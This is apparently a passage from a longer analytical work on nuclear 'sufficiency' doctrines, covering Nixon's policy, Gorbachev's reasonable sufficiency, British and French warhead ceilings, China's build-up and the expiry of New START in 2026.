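Richard Nixon had campaigned for nuclear superiority, but after taking office in January 1969 he adopted the word "sufficiency". His 1971 foreign policy report to Congress gave it two meanings, under the heading *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*. Militarily, it meant being able to inflict enough damage to deter an attack. Politically, it meant having forces "adequate to prevent us and our allies from being coerced".

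The political meaning of sufficiency changed how a Soviet gain affected the requirement, because additional Soviet missiles that posed no threat to American submarines might still make allies doubt American resolve. Nixon wrote that the relationship between the two forces had to prevent anyone from underestimating that resolve. The requirement therefore depended partly on relative force size again, as it would under a ratio threshold. Nixon thought small numerical advantages had little military relevance, but he never said how large a Soviet lead would be too large.

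The report also described an upper limit, under which American forces should not have numbers or characteristics that the Soviet Union could reasonably interpret as preparation for a disarming attack. Nixon said that for this reason he had hardened silos and deployed defences instead of increasing the number of missiles and bombers. He defended MIRVs as a way to preserve the ability to retaliate, arguing that they lacked the numbers, accuracy and explosive power to threaten Soviet silos. He also warned that the United States would respond to major Soviet improvements that threatened the balance.

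Such a flexible definition could fit almost any decision. When a reporter asked David Packard, Nixon's deputy defense secretary, what sufficiency meant, he reportedly said that it was a good word to use in a speech and meant nothing more. Njolstad agrees that the Pentagon changed the terminology but not the substance when it announced the doctrine in March 1971. He attributes Nixon's restraint largely to the Vietnam War and public hostility to military spending, which ruled out a large strategic build-up.

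The interim agreement of May 1972 froze both countries' launchers for five years. It turned the American total into a ceiling, but it did not limit MIRVs.

### Limited options, equivalence and the 1980s build-up

James Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, wanted the president to have choices other than a massive attack on Soviet society. In 1974 he announced a policy of limited nuclear options, such as striking a small number of military targets. He also called for "essential equivalence", meaning that the two arsenals should be roughly equal overall and look equal to other governments. A Soviet lead in one category was acceptable if the United States led in another.

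Both ideas made it harder to say when the United States had enough. Options against military forces needed weapons suited to each kind of target, and the list of targets grew as Soviet forces did. Equivalence made the size of the Soviet arsenal matter even if the United States was sure it could retaliate. By 1980 defense secretary Harold Brown was arguing that the United States had to threaten whatever Soviet leaders valued most, including their military forces and their system of political control.

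Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had begun deploying MIRVs on its own large missiles. A second agreement, in 1979, restricted them only moderately. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as a response to these deployments. Many Americans feared that accurate Soviet warheads would soon be able to destroy most Minuteman missiles in their silos. Podvig, who had access to Soviet records, concludes that the danger was not real.

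Under President Reagan the United States deployed 100 B-1B bombers and 50 Peacekeeper missiles with ten warheads each, as well as new missile submarines and cruise missiles. Njolstad nevertheless finds that the launcher limits of 1966–67 lasted nearly two decades, well into Reagan's presidency. By then, however, the limits were a poor guide to how many targets the United States could attack.

### Was the precision false?

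The strategist Keith Payne (2010), who criticised Cold War planners for overconfidence, objects in *How Much is Enough* that sufficiency calculations presume a known link between the number of surviving weapons and an opponent's decision not to attack. To establish that link, a government would need to understand the opponent's goals, values, tolerance of risk and way of making decisions, all of which can change.

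Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* collects several official estimates of a sufficient arsenal, and they vary widely. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke thought 232 warheads were enough to destroy the Soviet Union, before allowing for losses. McNamara's figure in 1964 was 400 equivalent megatons. In 1990 Brown thought 1,000 warheads would deter very stably, while a former Air Force secretary, Thomas Reed, helped write a report in the early 1990s that recommended about 5,000. These officials were sizing forces for different tasks, but their estimates differ too much to treat any one number as a scientific result.

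McNamara's method is easier to defend as a check on spending. The table estimates physical damage, and McNamara admitted that the amount needed to deter was a judgment. Any government has to decide how many weapons to buy, and stating the assumptions behind that decision lets others challenge them. Kaysen could work out how unlikely the pessimistic case was only because the Pentagon had listed its assumptions.

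Payne's alternative is a large and varied force that can adapt to different opponents and survive unexpected failures. In an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *2016 United States Strategic Command Deterrence Symposium Special Edition* (2016), he concedes that this also involves considerable speculation but considers it more prudent. However, it gives planners no obvious point at which to stop adding weapons, since they can always imagine an opponent whom only another kind of threat would deter. Payne's objection to the choice of targets is harder to answer. If Soviet leaders cared more about their own survival and their army than about factories, even a perfect estimate of industrial damage would not have shown what deterred them.

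### Gorbachev's "reasonable sufficiency"

Soviet leaders had used similar language before they reduced anything. In January 1977 Leonid Brezhnev denied that the Soviet Union sought superiority or was going beyond what its defence required, while his government kept deploying MIRVs. Mikhail Gorbachev made sufficiency central to Soviet policy in February 1986, when he told the Communist Party congress that the country wanted to limit military potential to what was reasonably sufficient. He added that the actions of the United States and its allies still affected that limit.

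In May 1987 the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies declared that their military doctrine was defensive and that they would keep only the forces needed to repel an attack. Gorbachev later described the aim as forces strong enough to defend but too weak to attack. Neither statement set a number for those forces, and Soviet officers interpreted them differently from civilian reformers. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, wrote that Soviet troops would still need to mount a decisive offensive to defeat an invader, a requirement that could justify keeping most of their existing tanks.

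Gorbachev announced cuts at the United Nations on 7 December 1988 without asking NATO for anything in return. Over two years, the Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 people, around a tenth of the total. It would also remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from the European part of the country and from its allies' territory. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained to assault across rivers.

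The speech surprised Western governments. Douglas MacEachin, who headed Soviet analysis at the CIA, told a Senate committee that if his office had predicted such a cut a week earlier, people would have called its analysts crazy. NATO governments welcomed the announcement but noted how much would remain. By NATO's count, the Warsaw Pact had 51,500 tanks in Europe against its own 16,424. Removing 10,000 would leave the Pact with about 2.5 times as many tanks as NATO, down from about 3.1 times. Brent Scowcroft, the incoming national security adviser, said in January 1989 that Gorbachev might be trying to make trouble within the Western alliance.

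Western leaders became less suspicious as Soviet units began to leave. In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep no more than 275,000 troops in Europe. Andrew Kydd's account of Gorbachev's concessions as costly signals fits this sequence. The statements of 1986 and 1987 required little sacrifice, and Western governments largely discounted them. Withdrawing tanks and assault units meant giving up forces that a government planning an invasion would have wanted to keep.

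Economic strain was a major reason for the Soviet cuts. The CIA estimated that defence consumed 15 to 17 per cent of Soviet output, compared with about 6 per cent in the United States. The 1986 collapse in oil prices had also sharply reduced Soviet export earnings. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, told the Politburo in November 1988 that the government could not raise living standards without the reductions. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth consider economic decline the main cause of the Soviet retreat. The political scientist Robert English replied that leaders who did not share Gorbachev's ideas could have responded to the same decline by continuing to compete.

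English's reply is persuasive about the timing and form of the cuts. The economy had been slowing since the 1970s, but Brezhnev had not made large cuts in response. A decision to make the army less capable of attack explains why Gorbachev specifically removed river-crossing units from central Europe, while a need to save money does not. The doctrine probably helped him overrule officers who wanted to wait for a treaty. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had doubts about acting alone and stepped down as Gorbachev gave the speech, officially because of his health.

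The declaration had less effect on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union continued to deploy new long-range missiles after 1986, and most of its nuclear reductions came through treaties with the United States. It destroyed 1,846 missiles under the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and the United States destroyed 846. START I, the first treaty to cut long-range forces, limited each country to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Gorbachev and Bush signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

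## Have Britain and France kept to their warhead ceilings?

Britain and France did not join the treaties that cut the American and Soviet arsenals. Each reduced its forces after the Cold War and announced a ceiling on the number of warheads it would keep. A published ceiling is easier to test than a doctrine such as assured destruction, because anyone can see when it changes. Britain raised its ceiling in 2021, and France withdrew its ceiling in 2026.

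### Britain's ceilings

In the 1970s Britain had more than 400 nuclear warheads. It now relies entirely on Trident missiles aboard four submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. Governments of both main parties have called this force a "minimum" deterrent. In *The UK Nuclear Warhead Stockpile*, Freedman (2021) traces the warhead reductions behind that description. Britain set separate limits for its whole stockpile and for operationally available warheads, which are those on submarines or ready for quick loading.

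| Year of announcement | Operationally available | Whole stockpile | On each submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 200 | No figure | 48 |
| 2006 | Fewer than 160 | 225 (disclosed later) | 48 |
| 2010 | 120 | 180 by the mid-2020s | 40 |
| 2015 | 120 | 180 by the mid-2020s | 40 |
| 2021 | No figure | 260 | No figure |

To meet the 2010 pledge, Britain had to dismantle 45 warheads. Liam Fox, the defence secretary, said in 2011 that this work had begun and would take around 15 years, or about three warheads a year. The government repeated the pledge in 2015, a year after Russia seized Crimea. The ceiling therefore remained official policy despite a sharp deterioration in relations with the country Britain's warheads were mainly meant to deter. But Freedman sees no sign of substantial progress in dismantling after 2015.

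In March 2021 the UK government gave up its target of 180 warheads. Its *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* calls that target "no longer possible" and sets a ceiling of 260, citing "the evolving security environment, including the developing range of technological and doctrinal threats". Ministers also stopped publishing the numbers of operational warheads and of warheads and missiles at sea, arguing that ambiguity would complicate an attacker's calculations.

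Critics called this a 44 per cent increase. The Conservative MP Lewis (2021), in *Maximum Stockpiles and Minimum Deterrence*, objected that Britain had never come down to 180, so the real rise was from 225 to 260, or about 15 per cent. Lewis's figure is better for estimating how many warheads Britain might add, while the 44 per cent figure measures how far the government departed from its promise.

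*UK to Increase Cap on Nuclear Warhead Stockpile* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) quotes a spokesperson for the prime minister, Boris Johnson, who described 260 warheads as "a ceiling, not a target". It also cites an estimate by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, that Britain then had about 195. By March 2026 the Federation's estimate was 225, according to *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026). Britain may not have built 30 warheads in those five years, because if dismantling had largely stalled, as Freedman's account suggests, the stockpile may never have fallen far below 225. The government reconfirmed its nuclear policy in 2023.

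### The Moscow criterion

British planners traditionally sized the force to meet the Moscow criterion, which required Britain to be able to destroy the Russian capital, without American help if necessary. *Going Ballistic*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the test as Britain's ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an adversary, historically Russia and particularly Moscow. The requirement did not depend on the number or type of weapons the adversary had.

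More Russian missiles therefore don't change the British requirement as long as the submarine on patrol stays hidden, but better defences around Moscow raise it. Suppose that 24 warheads must get through and that every warhead works. A submarine carrying 40 can lose up to 16 to interceptors. If improved defences stop half the warheads, only 20 of the 40 arrive, and the submarine needs to carry 48. Britain would then need 24 more warheads to load three submarines, eight for each, before counting spares.

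Britain had faced this problem before, when the Soviet Union built interceptors around Moscow. It responded by developing Chevaline, a modification of its Polaris missiles that used decoys to confuse the defences. Britain did not need more warheads, and its stockpile fell slightly as Chevaline entered service in the 1980s. Freedman points out that Trident can aim several warheads at different targets, so extra warheads can now do some of what Chevaline's decoys did. Russian defences may explain why Britain wanted to respond in 2021, but adding warheads was only one possible response.

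The Integrated Review also mentions that other states are enlarging and diversifying their arsenals. Under the Moscow criterion, this matters only if the new weapons help Russia find or destroy submarines, and ministers did not suggest they did. Lewis wrote that adversaries' arsenals had never determined the size of the British stockpile. If so, part of the government's published explanation was irrelevant to its own standard.

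### Why did Britain choose 260?

The gap between 180 and 260 warheads has two parts, which may have different causes. Britain first cancelled an unfinished cut of 45 warheads, then allowed itself 35 more than the old ceiling.

Freedman's simplest explanation for the cancelled cut is that it proved difficult or expensive. RUSI mentions well-documented problems with the facilities that assemble and take apart British warheads. The cut's slow pace before 2021 also supports this explanation. If it is correct, Britain would probably have missed its target even without Russia's actions, and citing new threats gave ministers a more respectable reason.

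Slow dismantling cannot explain the additional 35. Ben Wallace, the defence secretary, said in interviews that Russia had invested heavily in missile defence and that Britain's deterrent had to remain credible. Lewis considered this the most likely reason. The next British warhead may serve for more than 40 years, and nobody knows how good Russian interceptors will be by then. But NTI's *Reversing Course* (2021) criticised the government for never explaining how more warheads would solve the problem. BASIC's *The Nuclear Weapons Dimensions of the 2021 Integrated Review* (2021) asked what 260 warheads could do that 180 could not.

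Britain could use the extra warheads to fill more missiles. Its next submarines will have eight operational missile tubes each, and a Trident missile can carry up to eight warheads. Three fully loaded submarines would therefore need 192 warheads, which is more than a stockpile of 180 but within one of 260. No official has said that Britain plans to load its submarines this way, but this calculation may explain why Freedman thought that dropping the limit of 40 warheads per submarine mattered as much as raising the stockpile ceiling.

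The phrase "doctrinal threats" suggests another purpose. The review accuses some states of developing nuclear systems for fighting wars as well as deterring them. Freedman and RUSI both discuss whether Britain wanted more scope to threaten a limited strike with a low-yield warhead. A submarine that fired one missile for this purpose would reveal something about its position and have fewer missiles left for retaliation. RUSI adds that Britain now names countries other than Russia that it may need to deter. Planning for limited strikes or for more countries would raise the "minimum" Britain needs, even if Moscow's defences stayed the same.

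Lewis also thought ministers might want headroom for the years when Britain replaces its current warheads with a new type, since both could be in the stockpile at once. The timing weakens this explanation, because Lewis did not expect the replacement until the late 2030s or early 2040s. RUSI also noted that the government could have announced a temporary increase if this had been its main concern.

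There is less evidence for political motives. Lewis thought it conceivable that the government wanted to reassure voters worried about cuts to the army. RUSI mentions media speculation that Britain was trying to persuade the US Congress to fund the W93, an American warhead on which Britain's own replacement warhead partly depends. Freedman argues more convincingly that earlier reductions had earned Britain little credit. In 2006 disarmament campaigners dismissed the latest cut as good housekeeping, and a parliamentary committee doubted that it had any operational significance. The government could therefore expect to lose little by raising the ceiling.

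Britain probably missed 180 because dismantling was delayed, and probably did not simply return to 225 because it was uncertain about Russian defences and wanted more flexible options. We cannot tell from public evidence how much each reason contributed, because the government has published no calculation leading to 260.

Labour leader Keir Starmer, then in opposition, said the decision broke with the goal of successive prime ministers and had no stated strategic purpose. Ministers cited the changed security environment, the type of excuse that removed most of the audience costs in the survey experiments.

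### French strict sufficiency

France built its policy on a similar idea, "strict sufficiency." President Nicolas Sarkozy introduced the term in a 2008 speech, according to Fayet's *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen* (2026). It means that France keeps only enough weapons to inflict damage no aggressor would accept, and does not try to match larger arsenals. Sarkozy announced that France would have fewer than 300 warheads. CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026) calls this number the benchmark for strict sufficiency and notes that Presidents François Hollande and Emmanuel Macron both repeated it.

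The French stockpile had reached more than 540 warheads before reductions began in the early 1990s. By 2026, outside analysts estimated it at about 290. That was fewer than ten warheads below France's published limit, so almost any deliberate increase would have exceeded it.

Macron ordered an increase in France's warheads on 2 March 2026, in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany. The speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (Macron 2026), gives four reasons: improvements in competitors' defences, the rise of regional powers, the possibility of adversaries coordinating, and the risks of nuclear proliferation. Macron did not say how many warheads France would add and, to "cut short any speculation", announced that it would stop publishing figures on its arsenal.

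Like better defences, coordination between adversaries would raise the number of warheads France needs, because it might have to retaliate against two countries after a single crisis. Macron said that no "combination of adversaries" should be able to contemplate an attack without being certain of suffering damage it would not recover from. That is harder than deterring Russia alone.

Macron denied that France was joining an arms race and ruled out using nuclear weapons on the battlefield. He said an expensive contest in numbers would be pointless because France did not need an arsenal as large as its adversaries' to inflict such damage. It is reasonable to distinguish a ratio threshold from a task threshold in this way, but France can refuse parity and still react to its rivals' defences.

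France was responding partly to defences it expected rivals to build, as the United States did when it prepared for Soviet interceptors in the 1960s. Macron said in the same speech that France's newest submarine warhead was designed to penetrate all defences, and Fayet notes that Macron did not question whether existing French weapons could get through. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a brochure the French defence ministry issued after the speech, explains that France is anticipating future defences.

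### How large will the increase be?

*France Seeks to Strengthen Nuclear Deterrence in Europe* (2026), an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM, predicts that France will add several dozen warheads rather than several hundred, citing the French parliament's difficulty in passing the year's budget. Nuclear deterrence already takes about 13 per cent of annual defence spending. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, said production of the new warheads would fall within the current military spending plan, which runs to 2030.

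France could add several dozen warheads without building more submarines. *Dossier préparatoire au discours du Président de la République* (2026), a press file issued before the speech, says the navy has three sets of 16 submarine missiles, each able to carry several warheads. One more warhead on each missile would add 48. Fayet mentions this option and a second, adding more single-warhead cruise missiles for aircraft. Macron announced no increase in submarines or nuclear-capable aircraft.

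France's supply of weapons-grade material limits how many warheads it can build. It dismantled its plants for producing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, so new warheads will have to use material recovered from old ones. The stockpile has fallen by about 250 warheads since its peak. France could probably reverse much of that reduction, but it could not approach the size of the Russian or American arsenal without new production plants.

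### Did France abandon its doctrine or apply it?

Macron said that France had always set levels strictly consistent with the operational effectiveness of its deterrent, but he did not use the phrase "strict sufficiency". Fayet thinks the spirit of the concept survived, although she links the phrase's absence to a major change in French capabilities. CSIS argues that sufficiency was never a fixed quantity and that Macron replaced a static ceiling with one that responds to defences. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes the speech as a clarification of long-standing principles.

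Finaud, vice-president of a French disarmament organisation, calls the speech a clear retreat from the traditional doctrine. Jean-Marie Collin (2026) of ICAN France, part of an international campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, calls the decision a real step backwards that would provoke other powers and feed the arms race.

The disagreement is partly about which threshold France had declared. France can enlarge its arsenal and still keep to its doctrine if sufficiency meant being able to inflict unacceptable damage, but it has dropped the threshold if sufficiency meant having fewer than 300 warheads. French leaders stated both standards together for 18 years, so foreign governments could reasonably treat the number as part of the commitment.

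The task has also become less clear. Earlier presidents spoke of inflicting "unacceptable damage", and most since 2001 described the targets as an adversary's centres of power. Fayet points out that Macron used neither expression. He said that no state, however powerful, could escape a French strike, and that none, however vast, would recover from it. The ministry's brochure still refers to unacceptable damage, but calls the president's latest speech the only authoritative statement of nuclear doctrine. Fayet thinks Macron's silence about targets may mean France has widened the list.

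Another possible reason for the increase, CSIS suggests, is that 290 warheads might have been enough to deter adversaries, but European allies, used to American ideas about nuclear protection, wanted a larger force. French officials have always denied any link between the size of the arsenal and the protection of Europe, so this remains an outside interpretation. If it is right, the increase fits strict sufficiency poorly, because the added warheads would reassure allies without being needed for retaliation. Nixon included that kind of political purpose in his version of sufficiency.

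### What can outsiders still check?

In both countries, the language of adequacy outlasted the number attached to it.

| | Britain in 2021 | France in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ceiling | 180 by the mid-2020s | Fewer than 300 |
| New ceiling | 260 | None |
| Language the government kept | "Minimum" deterrent | An arsenal "always sufficient" and at the "lowest possible level" |
| Figures it stopped publishing | Operational warheads, and warheads and missiles at sea | All figures on the arsenal |

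The French ministry's brochure says that neither the increase nor the end of disclosure alters the commitment to the lowest possible level. Nobody outside the government can now test that statement. An increase of 20 or 150 warheads would be consistent with it, as long as French officials said the environment required it.

Britain's remaining ceiling is more useful. A stockpile of more than 260 warheads would break a specific public commitment, even if nobody found out for years. Outsiders would struggle to detect smaller changes. Lewis cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimate of 215 British warheads for the start of 2020, while the Federation of American Scientists estimated 195 a year later. The estimates differed by 20 when Britain was still publishing operational limits. Its new ceiling allows only 35 more warheads than the old one, so errors of this size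 could hide most of a build-up. They could also hide much of a French increase of several dozen.

Other published details have disappeared too. In its press file, France gave the number of submarine missiles and said each could carry several warheads. The brochure issued after the speech omits both. The press file also described France as showing "transparency" about its nuclear forces, while the brochure uses "lisibilité", roughly legibility or clarity. France still explains its doctrine and offers visits and dialogue, but these do not reveal how many warheads are on each missile.

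Historians may eventually learn the numbers from archives. Until then, they can count submarines and aircraft, follow budgets and look for unusual activity at warhead plants, but this evidence would not show whether a government had stopped at the level it privately considered enough. It will therefore be much harder to tell whether a future British or French threshold limits what the government builds.

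Fayet thinks France's decision to end disclosure has both advantages and drawbacks. It leaves adversaries uncertain and gives French negotiators more room in any future arms control talks, but it also gives up the moral advantage of being more open than other nuclear powers when many of them are becoming more secretive. Secrecy may also lead a cautious rival to build more weapons than it needs, because outsiders can overestimate a hidden stockpile. Freedman recalls that until the late 1990s, outsiders could only speculate about the size of Britain's stockpile and usually exaggerated it.

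### Allies, Russia and the disarmament treaty

Allies reacted differently to the two decisions. In 2021 Germany's foreign minister, Heiko Maas, criticised Britain, saying that countries opposed to larger arsenals could not expand their own. In March 2026 Germany set up a nuclear steering group with France on the day Macron announced his increase. Britain, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark also agreed to take part in what Macron called "forward deterrence", which may include joint exercises and temporary deployments of French nuclear-capable aircraft. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

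The allies may have given this support because many had become less confident of American protection and the offer of cooperation was new, rather than because they wanted more warheads. Their support still made the increase easier to announce. France gave up a ceiling and gained closer partners in the same speech, whereas Britain had offered its allies little in exchange in 2021.

Russia condemned both moves. In 2021 its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that British warheads should be taken into account in the balance between Russia and the United States, according to *UK decision to build up nuclear arsenal defies disarmament logic*, from the Russian state news agency TASS. In 2026 she called the French plan highly destabilising and a potential threat, according to Reuters' *Russia says France's plan to expand its nuclear arsenal is destabilising*. TASS's *Paris’ plans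 to increase nuclear arsenal part of anti-Russian policies* reports that she objected to a "non-transparent" expansion. In another TASS report, she said Russia would have to include the British and French increases in its military planning.

These statements are weak evidence that Russia will build more. Condemning a rival is easy, and the increases are small. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the world's military stockpiles contained about 9,745 warheads in January 2026. Another 50 in France would add about 0.5 per cent. Russia could still use the increases to justify weapons it already wanted, or to insist that Britain and France be included in any successor to New START, the US-Russian treaty that lapsed weeks before Macron spoke.

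Few others had copied the earlier reductions either. When Tony Blair announced a cut in 2006, he said Britain was setting an example for others, but Freedman concludes that none followed it.

Both increases also raised questions under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and achieving disarmament, but sets no limit on warhead numbers. In 2021 a United Nations spokesman said Britain's decision was contrary to its obligations under the article. The next day he said he was not giving a legal opinion and called the decision inconsistent with the nuclear states' disarmament commitments. The British government said its attorney general had found no breach.

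The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the immediate obstacle was a dispute between the United States and Iran, but that the five nuclear states recognised by the treaty, including Britain and France, had also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The day before the conference ended, Britain, France and the United States jointly urged nuclear states to hold talks that would promote "mutual transparency".

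The failed draft would have required a structured discussion, at the next conference, of the national reports that nuclear states submit on their arsenals. France had previously published information about the size of its arsenal in such reports. The draft failed less than three months after France stopped publishing the figures, so governments that wanted to question the French increase lost a forum for doing so.

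## Do China, the United States, India and Pakistan stop at the minimum they declare?

China, India and Pakistan have never published ceilings that outsiders could test, as Britain and France did. Each says it keeps only the minimum it needs, and each faces a stronger rival whose gains can raise that minimum. American missile defences and precision weapons threaten China's ability to retaliate, China's missiles threaten India's ability to do so, and India's missiles threaten Pakistan's. The United States has far more warheads than the other three combined, but American officials now ask whether the growth of China's arsenal means the United States needs more too.

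SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, estimates how many warheads each country holds every January. Its estimates suggest that the arsenals of China, India and Pakistan have not grown at the same rate.

| January | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 240 | 60–80 | 70–90 |
| 2015 | 260 | 90–110 | 100–120 |
| 2020 | 320 | 150 | 160 |
| 2025 | 600 | 180 | 170 |

### China's unnumbered minimum

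China said in its 2019 defence white paper that it keeps its nuclear capabilities at the minimum level required for national security. It repeated the wording in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, although its stockpile had roughly doubled in between.

China has either doubled or tripled its arsenal in seven years, depending on which estimate for 2019 is used. The Pentagon's estimate was around 200 warheads, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*, while two former Biden administration officials quoted by Amato put it at about 300. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, puts the total at more than 600 in November 2026. Reif (2026), in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*, reports that American officials expect about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030 and possibly 1,500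 by 2035. In its annual report of December 2025, the Pentagon found that production had slowed in 2024 but kept the forecast for 2030.

### Why is China building?

Chinese officials and many Western scholars point to American weapons that could leave China unable to retaliate. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11. If China had 100 warheads able to reach the United States and an American first strike destroyed 90 of them, the interceptors could engage all ten that were left. If China had 300 and the strike destroyed the same share, 30 would survive and at least 19 would get through. With 600, 60 would survive and at least 49 would get through.

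This better explains why China added warheads than why it added so many. Wu's simulations suggested that China lived for decades with a poor chance of retaliating, so 19 warheads would have been a large improvement. Chinese planners may expect much stronger defences in future. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and China could have been building against defences it expected, much as the United States did in the 1960s. President Trump's order for work on a nationwide missile shield, later named Golden Dome, cannot have caused China to build its new missile silos, because he gave it in January 2025, more than three years after satellite images revealed them.

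Status may also matter. In December 2012 Xi Jinping told the commanders of China's missile force that the force supported the country's standing as a major power. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Chinese leaders came to see a larger arsenal as a way to make the United States accept China's rise. If he is right, they would judge their arsenal against the American one, and better protection for Chinese missiles would not satisfy them. The former officials Amato quotes also think that China wants an arsenal equivalent to those of Russia and the United States.

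A third possibility is that China has changed what it wants nuclear weapons to do. Reif describes a force that China can launch more quickly and use more flexibly, partly to control escalation in a nuclear war. The US Defense Intelligence Agency thinks China probably wants low-yield warheads for its regional missiles so it can respond proportionately to a limited attack. Reif says it is uncertain whether China wants such weapons to gain an edge in a conventional war, such as one over Taiwan, or to offset American advantages.

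The more than 300 missile silos China has recently built are consistent with both a fear of a first strike and a more ambitious strategy. Fixed silos are easier to find than mobile launchers, but an attacker would have to use at least 300 accurate warheads on them, or 600 at two per silo, even if many were empty. Silos also suit a country that plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Fear of a first strike probably best explains why the build-up began, but it is a less convincing explanation for 1,500 warheads with several yields and ranges.

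### Can a minimum without a number be broken?

Under the force-size formula, China's wording allows a wide range of minimums. If 50 warheads must arrive, half the force survives, 80 per cent of the survivors work and the enemy has no defences, the minimum is 125. If only a quarter survives and defences stop half of the working warheads, the same task requires 500. China publishes neither the task nor its estimates of survival and penetration, so no stockpile figure alone could prove that it had exceeded its minimum.

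Other evidence could still count against the claim. China might build weapons suited to destroying an enemy's missiles before launch, which retaliation against cities does not require. Or China might keep building after the threat receded, for example if the United States accepted limits on its defences. Neither would be conclusive, because an accurate missile can also be used in retaliation and a government can always cite some other threat.

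China has also changed its conditions for accepting limits. In 1982 it told the United Nations that it would join in reductions once the two superpowers had stopped testing and producing nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals. When large cuts became likely later in the decade, Chinese diplomats dropped the 50 per cent figure and began asking for drastic reductions. American and Russian stockpiles have fallen by more than 80 per cent since 1982. On the day the last treaty limiting them expired in February 2026, a Chinese spokesman said that China's forces were still "not at all on the same scale", as CBS News reported, but he did not say how close in scale they would have to be for China to accept limits.

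If China declared a limit on its warheads, the number would be useful even without inspectors. Reif argues that the United States could avoid planning for the worst case if it knew China had an end point in mind. China's silence makes an attack on its force harder to plan, but it also means American planners must size their own forces against a forecast of 1,500 warheads.

### The American debate over two rivals

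The United States has been more specific about how much is enough. In June 2013, after a long review, American military leaders concluded that the planned force would be "more than adequate". According to the Arms Control Association's *SECTION 2* (2014), they also found that it could shrink by up to a third, from 1,550 deployed strategic warheads to about 1,000. President Obama wanted Russia to make a similar cut, but Russia was not interested, so the United States stayed at 1,550 even though it had publicly said that about 1,000 would be enough.

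In 2012 the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence told Congress that Russia could not gain a militarily significant advantage from any plausible expansion of its nuclear arsenal, even if it cheated on its treaty obligations (quoted by the Arms Control Association). China's arsenal was then so small that a force able to deter Russia would deter China as well.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, updated this position in June 2023, saying that the United States did not need more nuclear weapons than its competitors combined in order to deter them. He was rejecting a ratio, much as Churchill did when he refused the two-power standard for the Royal Navy, but he left open whether the United States might need more weapons than it had.

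Four months later the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan panel appointed by Congress, concluded that existing modernisation plans were inadequate. It recommended preparing to load reserve warheads onto missiles and planning for a larger force in the longer term. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, the White House official responsible for arms control, warned that the United States might have to deploy more weapons in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the administration's nuclear employment guidance that year nevertheless did not order an increase.

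The guidance did change the task of American forces, which now had to deter Russia, China and North Korea simultaneously, "in peacetime, crisis, and conflict" (Howard, 2026, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*). In eleven years, officials had therefore gone from judging the force larger than necessary to judging that it might soon be too small, while the number of deployed warheads stayed much the same.

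### The end of New START

New START, which came into force in February 2011, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers (long-range missiles and bombers), of which no more than 700 could be deployed. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry.

This rule makes the American force look smaller than it is. Topwar.ru's Russian summary, *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год*, gives the estimates that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues published for February 2026. The United States had about 1,370 warheads on long-range missiles, 300 at bomber bases and 100 bombs in Europe. Under the treaty's rules, the missile warheads plus some 60 nuclear bombers, counted as one warhead each, come to roughly 1,430, about 120 below the limit.

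Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped sharing data, and the United States then stopped sharing its own. American officials later judged that Russia had stayed close to the warhead limit in 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year, but they found no large-scale violation.

New START could not be extended again, but on 22 September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Trump first called this a good idea, but that Washington had not formally answered when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wrote that day that the two countries should negotiate a new and better treaty instead. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the day before that a deal without China was impossible,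 although Trump had told an interviewer in January that he would make one.

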